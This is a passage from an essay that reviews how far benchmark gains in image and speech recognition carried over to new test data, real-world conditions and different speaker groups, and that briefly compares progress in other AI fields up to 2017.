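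"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared older and newer systems to test whether scores fell on new photographs because the systems had been tuned to the old test or because the new photographs differed from the old ones. Newer systems had benefited from more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, their scores should have fallen the most. Instead, they fell slightly less. A system's accuracy on the new photographs was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The systems also ranked in almost the same order on both tests. On CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller pictures, each point gained on the old test brought about 1.69 points on the new one.

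Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the distribution gap, meaning a difference between the photographs in the old and new test sets. When they filled the new set with only the easiest of their candidate photographs, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A small difference in how strictly people had filtered the photographs was apparently enough to change every system's accuracy by more than ten points.

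The slope of 1.11 depends on measuring accuracy in percentage points. Between AlexNet and the best network of 2018, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. But top-1 error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old photographs (from 43.5% to 17.1%) and only 2.0 on the new ones (from 56.0% to 27.8%). Over six years, that is a halving time of about 4.5 years on the old test and 6 years on the new one. This difference is not a reason to suspect that the networks were tuned to the old test, because harder photographs could produce the same pattern, and the systems rank in the same order on any scale.

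Top-5 error in the contest halved every 1.9 years, while the top-1 error of single networks fell much more slowly. The contest's rate therefore generalises poorly, even to a different way of scoring the same photographs.

AlexNet lost as much accuracy on the new photographs as its successors did, so the drop described as five lost years doesn't cancel the progress from AlexNet to the later models. The drop does show that the absolute scores, including the ones people compared with the human figure, depended on the particular set of photographs used in the test.

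### Familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

People who upload photographs to Flickr choose what to show. They usually photograph chairs upright, from the front or side, in a room with a table. A network can learn to rely on these patterns, and testing it on photographs from the same source won't show whether it has.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) removed these habits in *ObjectNet*. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), an orientation for the object, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). To avoid suggesting a typical example, the app showed workers a rotating box in place of the object, never a picture of it. The researchers checked the 95,824 photographs they received and kept 50,000, showing objects from 313 categories.

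Barbu and colleagues made the pictures easy in other respects. The objects are near the centre and mostly unobstructed, and many of the backgrounds are plain. They tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 of the 313 categories that also appear in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories.

A person can still easily recognise a chair lying on its side on a kitchen floor, so the drop is good evidence for the critics. It resembles Marcus's Breakout example, in which raising the paddle made the program fail. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of the angles and objects are difficult for people too, which may explain some of the drop, but not all 40 points.

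Further training on part of ObjectNet improved the networks' scores only a little. By contrast, networks had often adapted to other image collections after a few examples, which suggests that they were learning patterns specific to each collection.

Newer networks also did better than older ones on ObjectNet. Scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet rose together between 2012 and 2018, but the gap between them remained wide throughout.

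### Mistakes in the answer key

A high score can also mislead if the labels are wrong. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues had people reassess the labels of ImageNet's validation photographs, which most researchers used to compare their designs. Each photograph originally had only one label, even when several were correct. The researchers allowed more than one, and estimated that their new labels removed over half of the mistakes.

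Judged by the new labels, some of the most recent networks were more accurate than the original labels. When these networks disagreed with the original labels, they were often right, but the old test counted their answers as errors.

Beyer and colleagues also found that gains on the old labels still went along with gains on the new ones, but less closely than before. Some of the later progress on ImageNet therefore seems to have come from predicting quirks of the old labels, such as which of two visible objects the original annotators had chosen to name. The gains of 2012 to 2015 were too large for this to matter much, but it matters more when the top networks' scores differ by only a percentage point or two.

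### Does a better ImageNet network do better elsewhere?

ObjectNet and the reassessed labels both keep ImageNet's categories. Most people who use image recognition need other categories, such as crop diseases or types of land seen from above, and they rarely have a million labelled pictures. They usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet and train it a little more on their own data. This method, called transfer learning, gives a stricter test of whether progress on ImageNet was progress in vision.

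Simon Kornblith and colleagues ran that test on a large scale in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018). They took 16 networks with ImageNet top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and applied them to 12 other image collections with 2,040 to 75,750 training pictures each. They used each network in three ways: keeping the trained network fixed and fitting only a simple classifier on top, continuing to train the whole network on the new pictures, and training the same design from scratch.

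Networks that scored higher on ImageNet almost always scored higher on other image collections too, when they kept what they had learned from ImageNet. The correlation was 0.99 when the networks were left fixed and 0.96 when they were trained further. On this evidence, ImageNet accuracy was an excellent guide to which network to choose. But some training tricks that raised ImageNet scores slightly made the fixed networks much worse at other tasks, and prior training on ImageNet hardly helped on two small collections that required very fine distinctions.

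Kaiming He and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in object detection, a different kind of task. Using deeper networks was enough on its own to improve their results by a relative 28% on COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes.

Five years later, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They pointed out that researchers had assembled the usual test collections from web images to compare models. They instead chose six collections that people had gathered to solve practical problems, including satellite images and pictures from the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in forests. They tested networks with ImageNet accuracy ranging from 57% to 83%. On several of the six collections, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

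This finding is more striking because Fang and colleagues tested networks spanning 26 percentage points of ImageNet accuracy, against 9 in the earlier study, and a real relationship should be easier to see over a wider range. The most likely explanation for the different results is that ImageNet progress carries over to pictures that resemble ImageNet, such as web photographs of food, cars and pets. Blurred photographs of animals at night and satellite images of farmland do not resemble it. On some of the practical tasks, randomly altering the training pictures (a standard technique called data augmentation) improved the results when a better network design did not.

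### How narrow were the gains?

Critics in 2017 made claims of different strengths about image recognition, and the evidence treats them differently.

The gains extended beyond the original test. Newer networks also did better on previously unseen photographs, on ObjectNet, which includes pictures of overturned chairs, and on a dozen other image collections from the web. Recht and colleagues looked for signs that the test set had been overused, in conditions that should have made those signs easier to find, but the ranking of networks hardly changed.

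The AI Index's warning about slight changes to a task is much better supported. Accuracy fell 11 points when networks were tested on a new batch of photographs, even though the task was the same. It fell more than 40 points when the photographs showed objects from random angles and in random rooms. Test scores were a rough guide to which of two networks would do better, at least on similar pictures, but were very little help in predicting how often either would be wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

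The networks may have learned something about what objects look like and a lot about how people photograph them, with better networks learning more of both. That would explain why scores rose on every related test but the gap remained. It also fits Marcus's view that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly, though it leaves open whether better extrapolation requires a different kind of system or just more varied examples.

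In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million internet pictures with their captions. To classify a photograph, a user turns each category name into a short caption, and CLIP picks the caption that fits best. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled examples, matching a standard network that had trained on them. On ObjectNet, the standard network fell to about 33%, while CLIP scored about 72%.

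So the gap that Barbu and colleagues had found was not a permanent feature of deep learning. A sceptic can reply that 400 million pictures from the internet must include plenty of chairs at odd angles, so CLIP was still interpolating, but across a much wider range of examples. That may well be true. It makes no difference to someone who needs a chair recognised, but it matters for forecasting because it implies that performance will still drop on images unlike the training data.

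### Machine vision in 2025 and 2026

Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning that one system handles both text and pictures. A user can ask a question about a photograph, so nobody needs to train a separate network for each set of categories, as they did in the ImageNet contest. Developers have therefore moved to harder tests, commonly including MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions from 30 disciplines that come with diagrams, charts or other images. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMMU score of 92.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

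A high score on MMMU can overstate a model's visual ability, because the text of some questions reveals the answer and others can be answered from general knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images. They wanted a test on which knowledge and language would help as little as possible.

The researchers started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and sorted the skills into 22 types. The skills include spotting small differences, following a line through a tangle, imagining a solid shape from another side, and continuing a pattern. The researchers gathered about 4,000 candidate images from the internet and discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. An annotator wrote a question and a full solution for each suitable image, and two experts independently checked that the answer was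 unambiguous and came from looking at the image. This left 388 questions.

Adults got 94.1% right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, got 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4% overall and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers these three models gave on some of the individual tasks.

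| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different item | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Find the same item | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Count the same patterns | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Complete a flat pattern | 100 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

The Decoder reports that the best model scored 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while people got every answer right. The results are also strangely uneven. Gemini scored 83.3% on a task that involves tracing lines through intersections, where most other models scored zero, but only 13.2% at connecting lines.

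In 2017, Brooks and Marcus took it for granted that machines could label what was in a picture, but doubted that they understood anything about it. By early 2026 the pattern had reversed, and models could answer a college-level question about a diagram yet lose track of a line that a child can follow with a finger. Success on the harder-looking task did not guarantee success on the easier-looking one. Assuming that it would is what Brooks meant by confusing performance with competence.

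All three models were among the leading general models of their time, yet Gemini scored more than three times as high as Claude. This gap suggests that the models don't share one fixed limit. Something in how the companies built or trained them evidently determined the result, rather than general ability as other tests measure it.

The format may also have lowered the models' scores. Most people solve a maze by drawing on it, but the models had to answer in words. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the questions so that image-generating models could draw the solution on the picture. These models showed promise at tracking lines and spotting differences, which the models that answered in words had struggled with, but were still unreliable overall.

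All of these scores date from January 2026, and the companies have since released newer models. The ImageNet record suggests that a score of 50% on a new visual test can improve quickly once developers start working on it. Chen and colleagues have already collected 1,400 training examples of the same kind as their test questions. A model trained on those may well score much higher on BabyVision. It would then need to be tested on new pictures, as Recht and Barbu did with ImageNet's winners, to see whether the gain holds outside the test.

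## How fast did speech recognition improve, and for whom?

Speech recognition was the other breakthrough that Brynjolfsson singled out in 2017. In 2016, a Microsoft team had announced that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers.

The usual measure is word error rate. Researchers line up a system's transcript with a reference transcript that people have made. They then count the words the system replaced with other words (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words,

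WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please send the signed form back to me by Friday" and the system writes "please send signed farm back to me by this Friday". The system left out "the", replaced "form" with "farm" and added "this". That is three mistakes for ten spoken words, so its word error rate is 30%. The formula gives all three mistakes the same weight, although only "farm" is likely to confuse a reader. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can add any number of words.

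### Switchboard from 1995 to 2021

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. These calls are hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and pronounce words unclearly. Since 2000, most researchers have reported results on the same two hours of calls, with 40 speakers and about 21,000 words.

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the early record. A good system had a word error rate of 43% in 1995. Cambridge University reached 19.3% in 2000 and IBM reached 15.2% in 2004, after which progress stalled.

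Systems of that period had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds the audio contained, and a language model estimated which words were likely to follow one another. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues showed that using a deep neural network as the acoustic model made the system much more accurate. Several groups soon reached error rates of 12 to 14% with simpler systems than before, and by May 2015 IBM had reached 8.0%.

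The record then changed hands several times in two years. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.2% in September 2016. The same group's next paper, which made the claim about professional transcribers, gives 5.8% in its revised version. IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017. That August, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported 5.1%.

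After that, progress slowed. IBM's next two records came in 2020, when *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model* (Tüske, Saon and colleagues) reached 4.7%, and in 2021, when *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury) reached 4.3%.

| Period | Word error rate | Average fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% | 4.3 years |
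| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% | 12 years |
| 2004–2015 | 15.2% to 8.0% | 6% | 12 years |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 4% | 15 years |

The error rate fell by a factor of ten in 26 years, halving every 7.8 years on average, but the yearly rate of decline was not even roughly constant. The 1995 and 2004 results come from other recordings, so the rates in the first three rows are approximate. The row for 2004 to 2015 combines a plateau and a sharp drop. If the error rate was still about 15% in 2011, it then halved about every four years until 2017. Even in its best years, speech recognition improved more slowly than the winning ImageNet entries, whose error halved every 1.9 years.

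The record looks like two S-curves, one for the older statistical methods and one for deep networks. That fits Kurzweil's idea that a new method takes over when an old one levels off. But deep networks arrived only after years of little progress, and a forecaster could not have predicted from the curve up to 2010 how long the wait would be.

The slowdown after 2017 is harder to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest possible error rate. Conversations contain mumbled words that careful listeners hear differently. When the Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes recordings of conversations, had people carefully transcribe similar calls, their transcripts differed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words. If an error rate of 4% on Switchboard were unavoidable, the avoidable error rate would have fallen from 4.0% in 2015 to 1.1% in 2017 and 0.3% in 2021. That means halving every 1.2 years in the first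 period and every 2.0 years in the second, a much milder slowdown. With a floor of 3%, the halving times would be 1.8 and 5.4 years.

The record also does not reflect some of the progress after 2017. In 2021 Tüske and colleagues reached an error rate of 5.0% with systems trained on 300 hours of transcribed calls. Microsoft had used about 2,000 hours to reach 5.1% four years earlier.

### Did machines match human transcribers?

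Before 2016, speech researchers usually put the human error rate on such calls at 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured the rate themselves.

To measure human accuracy, Microsoft's researchers added the test recordings, without saying so, to the dozens of hours of audio that an outside company already transcribed for Microsoft each week. One transcriber typed out each recording and another listened again to correct the result. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The researchers announced human parity and wrote that their system now beat people by a small margin, although the differences were not statistically significant.

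IBM doubted the human figures and hired the transcription company Appen to produce new ones. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a much more careful procedure. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. A fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. IBM then used the results of the transcriber who scored best on the test.

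| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers (Microsoft's measurement) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Best transcriber (IBM's measurement) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The two human figures are close on Switchboard but far apart on CallHome. Much of the CallHome difference comes from words the transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that context also mattered. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short pieces of one side, as its system did. The friends and relatives on CallHome talk about people and events a stranger doesn't know.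 Even with the whole conversation, IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times for a name that the reference spells "Bentsy".

Microsoft measured how accurately professionals transcribe in their ordinary work, while IBM measured something closer to the best people can do. Microsoft's figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its transcribers. IBM's is better for judging how much room for improvement remains, though Stolcke and Droppo point out that people could do better still if more of them worked on each call and discussed their disagreements. Xiong and colleagues accepted in August 2017 that human accuracy varies with effort.

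The parity claim depended heavily on which estimate of human error was used. In May 2015, IBM's researchers extrapolated from past trends to predict that machines would reach human accuracy within a decade. They put the human error rate at 4%, four points below their own system's. Microsoft claimed parity 17 months later. By then, better systems had closed about 2.2 points of the gap, and a higher estimate of human error had closed about 1.9. The record error rate as of 2021 is still slightly above 4%.

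CallHome was a better test of whether the skill carried over. Nearly all the training recordings were calls between strangers, and only 15 of IBM's 1,975 hours came from CallHome. The error rate of IBM's best human transcriber was a third higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while that of IBM's system was nearly twice as high. So in 2017 the system was close to a careful human on the kind of call it had mostly trained on, but far behind on CallHome. By 2021 it had caught up on CallHome too. On two other sets of calls, it came within half a percentage point of the human error rates.

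The Switchboard test was also flawed because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues thought this helped the systems, which are very good at memorising how a particular person talks. To check, Stolcke and Droppo compared the four new speakers with the rest. Microsoft's system did worse on the new speakers (a 7.5% error rate against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers, who had trained on none of the voices (7.7% against 6.0%). The four new speakers were therefore probably just harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out some advantage, though, and in 2021 IBM's team still listed the overlap as one reason its system had beaten the human figure.

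People and machines made surprisingly similar mistakes. Both mostly got short words wrong, such as "a", "it" and "and", and they tended to make more errors with the same speakers. The exception was that Microsoft's system often confused "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to go on. People rarely mix these up. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors, most of whom had some background in speech processing, were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, not significantly better than guessing.

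### Real telephone calls in 2020

Four years after Microsoft's parity claim, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the company Avaya, tested three leading commercial systems in *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020). They used 50 call-centre conversations about subjects such as insurance, travel bookings and telephone contracts, as well as Switchboard and CallHome.

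| System | Switchboard | CallHome | Call-centre conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, roughly half the commercial systems' rates on the same recordings. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Researchers usually give their systems speech that someone has already cut into separate utterances, but the commercial systems received five-minute stretches and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also use language models fitted to the type of conversation in the test, while a commercial system has to handle any kind of speech.

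About half of the gap between the 5% error rate in the headlines and the roughly 18% on real calls therefore came from testing ordinary products instead of research systems. The other half came from the recordings. The headline figure was for the easier of the two old benchmarks. All three systems did about as badly on the harder one, CallHome, as on the call-centre conversations, so CallHome was a good guide to real use.

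Szymański and colleagues could not name the systems or release the calls for legal reasons, so nobody else can repeat the test. They suggest that people who used voice assistants every day might have thought speech recognition was solved because people talk to machines in short, tidy phrases. This differs enough from how people talk to each other that a classifier in an earlier study could tell from the sound alone, with 81% accuracy, whether someone was addressing a person or Amazon's Alexa.

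### Black and white speakers in 2020

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length.

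The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was proportionally similar in every system. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers. Even Microsoft's error rate for white speakers was about three times the 5.1% its researchers had reported on Switchboard.

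Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap, and their results suggest that the systems' acoustic models had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said exactly the same short phrases. Vocabulary did not explain it, because the systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The language models did not seem to be the cause either. The companies kept theirs secret, so the researchers tested three public ones instead, and Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier for all three to predict.

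Different projects recorded the Black speakers, who came from three places in the eastern United States, and the white speakers, who came from two in California. These differences are unlikely to explain the gap in error rates. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, were recorded for the same collection as the other Black speakers, but their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. They also used the fewest features of African American English. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features, the median was 38%.

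### What one system can do now

The 2020 results come from products that companies have long since replaced. Many newer systems are based on Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet. That is more than 300 times as much as the 2017 Switchboard systems used.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the widest current comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, and it covered 86 of them by 27 March 2026. For short English clips, each system's score is its average word error rate over eight sets of recordings, which include audiobooks, business meetings, calls with investors, lectures and speeches in the European Parliament. The best score was 5.42%, from a system by the company Cohere whose weights anyone can download. Whisper's large version 3 scored 7.44%.

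One system now averages about the same error rate across eight kinds of speech as the record holders of 2017 achieved on one kind, using models they had fitted to it. This is the strongest sign that the gap Szymański and colleagues found has narrowed, at least for clear English. Transcription has also become faster. Cohere's system transcribes an hour of speech in about seven seconds on a single graphics chip, while IBM's transcribers needed more than half a day.

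These are still benchmark scores, and Srivastav and colleagues can't guarantee that no developer trained on the test recordings, though using many test sets makes an odd result on one easier to spot. They also cut the audio into clips of at most 30 seconds, which avoids one of the difficulties that doubled the error rates in 2020.

Error rates are higher in a separate ranking that uses longer recordings. The best system, from ElevenLabs, averaged 7.32%, and the best with downloadable weights averaged 9.73%. One of the four sets in this ranking is CORAAL, the collection from which Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers. If the ElevenLabs system still got 35% of the words wrong on CORAAL, its average over the four sets would be at least 8.75%. If its error rate was 5% on each of the other three sets, it would be about 14% on CORAAL. Recognition of African American English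 has therefore almost certainly improved. But the ranking has no matched group of white speakers, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has closed.

Other evidence suggests that scale has not closed the gaps between groups of speakers. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites 2024 evaluations in which Whisper and similar models still performed unevenly for speakers of African American English. It leaves open whether more data and larger models will remove the remaining difference. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the gap for child speakers also persists in Whisper models of every size.

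Transcribing several people talking at once is still harder than transcribing one person talking for a long time. In 2019, systems got 46 to 73% of the words wrong on recordings of dinner parties. A current test, *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), uses 297 long videos in six languages, and models must write down who spoke, when, and what they said. An ordinary word error rate doesn't measure whether a model correctly identified who spoke or when.

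In live conversation, a voice assistant has to start interpreting a sentence before it has heard the end, but most tests let a system process the whole recording first. Apple's system, which came last in 2020, transcribed speech as the audio came in, while the other four apparently waited for the whole clip. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that this difference explained Apple's result.

### From about 100 languages to 1,600

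The largest recent change is in the number of languages covered. Whisper covers 99. In November 2025 Meta released a system that covers more than 1,600 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had handled before.

In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, which taught it the general patterns of speech sounds. They then needed far less transcribed speech for each language. Many languages had no transcribed recordings, so the researchers worked with local organisations that paid native speakers to make them.

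The results depend heavily on how much transcribed speech a language has. Keren and colleagues report character error rates, which are calculated like word error rates but with letters instead of words. The average was about 3% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18% for the 546 with less than 10 hours. Word error rates would be higher, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. A transcript with an 18% character error rate may be good enough for searching an archive of recordings but would need a lot of correction before publication.

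On a test of 81 languages that Whisper also covers, Meta's largest model had an average error rate of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper. Whisper was slightly more accurate on eight languages with plenty of data, with an error rate of 2.0% against 2.4%. Meta also built a version that can try to transcribe a language it wasn't trained on if given a few recordings with transcripts, though it is less accurate than a model trained on that language.

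Supporting more languages can make a model less accurate in English. A later version of Meta's model has a word error rate of 8.14% on the leaderboard's short English clips, behind more than 50 other systems. When the chip company NVIDIA extended one of its models from 4 languages to 25, the model's English error rate rose from 6.50% to 7.15%.

### Accents from 2021 to 2025

Covering more languages does not necessarily help people who speak English with an unfamiliar accent. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 well-known systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. Most of the speakers spoke English as a second language. For each set, the researchers compared standard American or British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

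The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the best system for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which contains the Irish speakers, the gap narrowed but then grew with each of the last few releases.

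Some new systems were much worse than older ones for some speakers. On one list of short sentences, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with MMS, which Meta released in 2023, than with a version of Whisper. Meta's 1,600-language model did worse than NVIDIA's best English system on spontaneous speech by people with foreign accents. The gap was 15 points for the hardest accent.

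The method makes the trend look somewhat worse than it is for a careful user. The Switchboard record includes only the best result so far, so it can never get worse, while Metzger and colleagues include every system they chose, whatever its purpose. MMS was meant to cover over a thousand languages, and anyone who needed English could have kept using Whisper. Metzger and colleagues also picked the worst accent in each set. But they treated standard English the same way, and its setbacks were smaller on average in all eight sets, significantly so in six.

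Metzger and colleagues think the reason is what developers test. The systems' technical reports describe 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, only 12 of which accounted for different accents at all. Every developer would have noticed if a new model got worse at standard American English, but they released three of the systems without any test that could have revealed the same problem for a Vietnamese or Ugandan speaker.

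## Were the gains of the 2010s confined to perception, and what happened next?

When critics called AI's progress narrow in 2017, fields other than image and speech recognition were also improving, and some had been for decades. But results in image and speech recognition had suddenly exceeded the old trend. "The gains were confined to perception" can therefore mean either that nothing else was improving or that deep learning had made a visible difference nowhere else. The evidence from the time is very different for these two claims.

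### What had improved by 2017

In her January 2017 survey, Constantin collected several years of scores in each field she could find and looked for a break in the trend when deep learning arrived.

| Field | Measure | Break with deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Accuracy on ImageNet | Yes, in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Yes, in 2011 |
| Chess | Elo rating | No |
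| Go | Elo rating | No, allowing for extra hardware |
| Language tasks | Accuracy | No |
| Translation | Overlap with a human translation | Unclear |
| Atari video games | Score relative to a human player | Unclear |

Her language tasks included analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The best programs had improved steadily to the level of an average applicant, and none of them used deep learning. The leading system for recognising paraphrases used an older statistical technique. Neural networks were first used for question answering in 2014 and did no better than expected from the earlier trend.

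In translation, apparent progress can depend heavily on the measure. Researchers usually use BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. The top score for Arabic to English showed no progress, at 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012. Google's new neural system of 2016 scored an unremarkable 0.404 from English to French, yet human judges rated its translations far better than the old system's, so quality had probably jumped without the score reflecting it. Progress on Atari games was unclear because Constantin had no results from before deep learning to compare with.

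She guessed that deep learning might suit images and sounds better than symbols. Marcus, in an April 2017 lecture in *Artificial General Intelligence*, was blunter about language understanding and doubted there had been "any real progress at all".

Constantin's table covers deep learning, but AI could also improve in other ways. Grace (2013) surveyed the longer record in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, a rate at which a program's odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is the unit of head start a strong player gives a weaker one. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in both games to faster hardware.

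Grace's best case for exponential growth was mixed integer programming, the search for the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send to each depot. Some programs for solving these problems had doubled in speed every year when tested on the same problems and hardware. Speed matters in its own right to anyone waiting for an answer, so this was real exponential progress, and it had nothing to do with perception or deep learning. Grace cautions that the field had drawn attention because it had improved so much, so it can't represent software in general.

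Machine learning improved the slowest of the areas in Grace's survey. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence reached about 90% accuracy in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008, so only about a third of the errors went away in sixteen years. Grace quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and frequent co-author of Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that most vision and language software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". He described a pattern in which a trivial method does fairly well, a moderate effort adds something, and after that every small gain takes enormous work. His example was a 1979 student project that extracted facts from newspaper stories with about 40% accuracy. More than three decades later, the best systems scored in the mid-60s, though on different tests.

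That was a fair description of the record up to 2012, but a poor forecast. Davis allowed for exceptions and had already noticed the neural network that won the ImageNet contest that autumn. Within five years, the best systems had passed or come close to human accuracy on both ImageNet and Switchboard.

In 2017, therefore, AI was also improving outside perception, but perception was nearly the only area where deep learning had clearly broken the old trend. Translation was already a possible exception, and Go was arguably another.

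### AlphaGo's extra hardware

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five, according to AI100. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and combined them with a search through possible continuations. Go is not a perception task, so the victory seemed to answer the critics directly.

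The day before the match began, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people should be slightly less surprised by AlphaGo's earlier win over the European champion, Fan Hui. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, while most rival programs came from one or two. AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games to learn from and, above all, far more computing power. The smallest version DeepMind tested ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip, and Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Across this range, AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2200 to well over 3000, and an 800-point lead means 100-to-1 odds of winning.

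In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. Experts who thought it was a decade away had relied on intuition.

Hardware is only part of the explanation, since Brundage also noted that AlphaGo's networks, without any search, beat every existing program that used it. But his adjustments explain why Constantin, who drew on his work, did not count Go as a break from the trend.

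Brundage's more lasting contribution was to distinguish general methods from general systems. AI research so far, he wrote, had produced "general approaches for building narrow systems rather than general approaches for building general systems". Learning methods related to the one behind AlphaGo could play Atari games, control robots and hold simple dialogues, but AlphaGo itself could only play Go. He added that progress on general methods need not bring much progress towards a general system, which would have to carry over what it had learned from one task to another.

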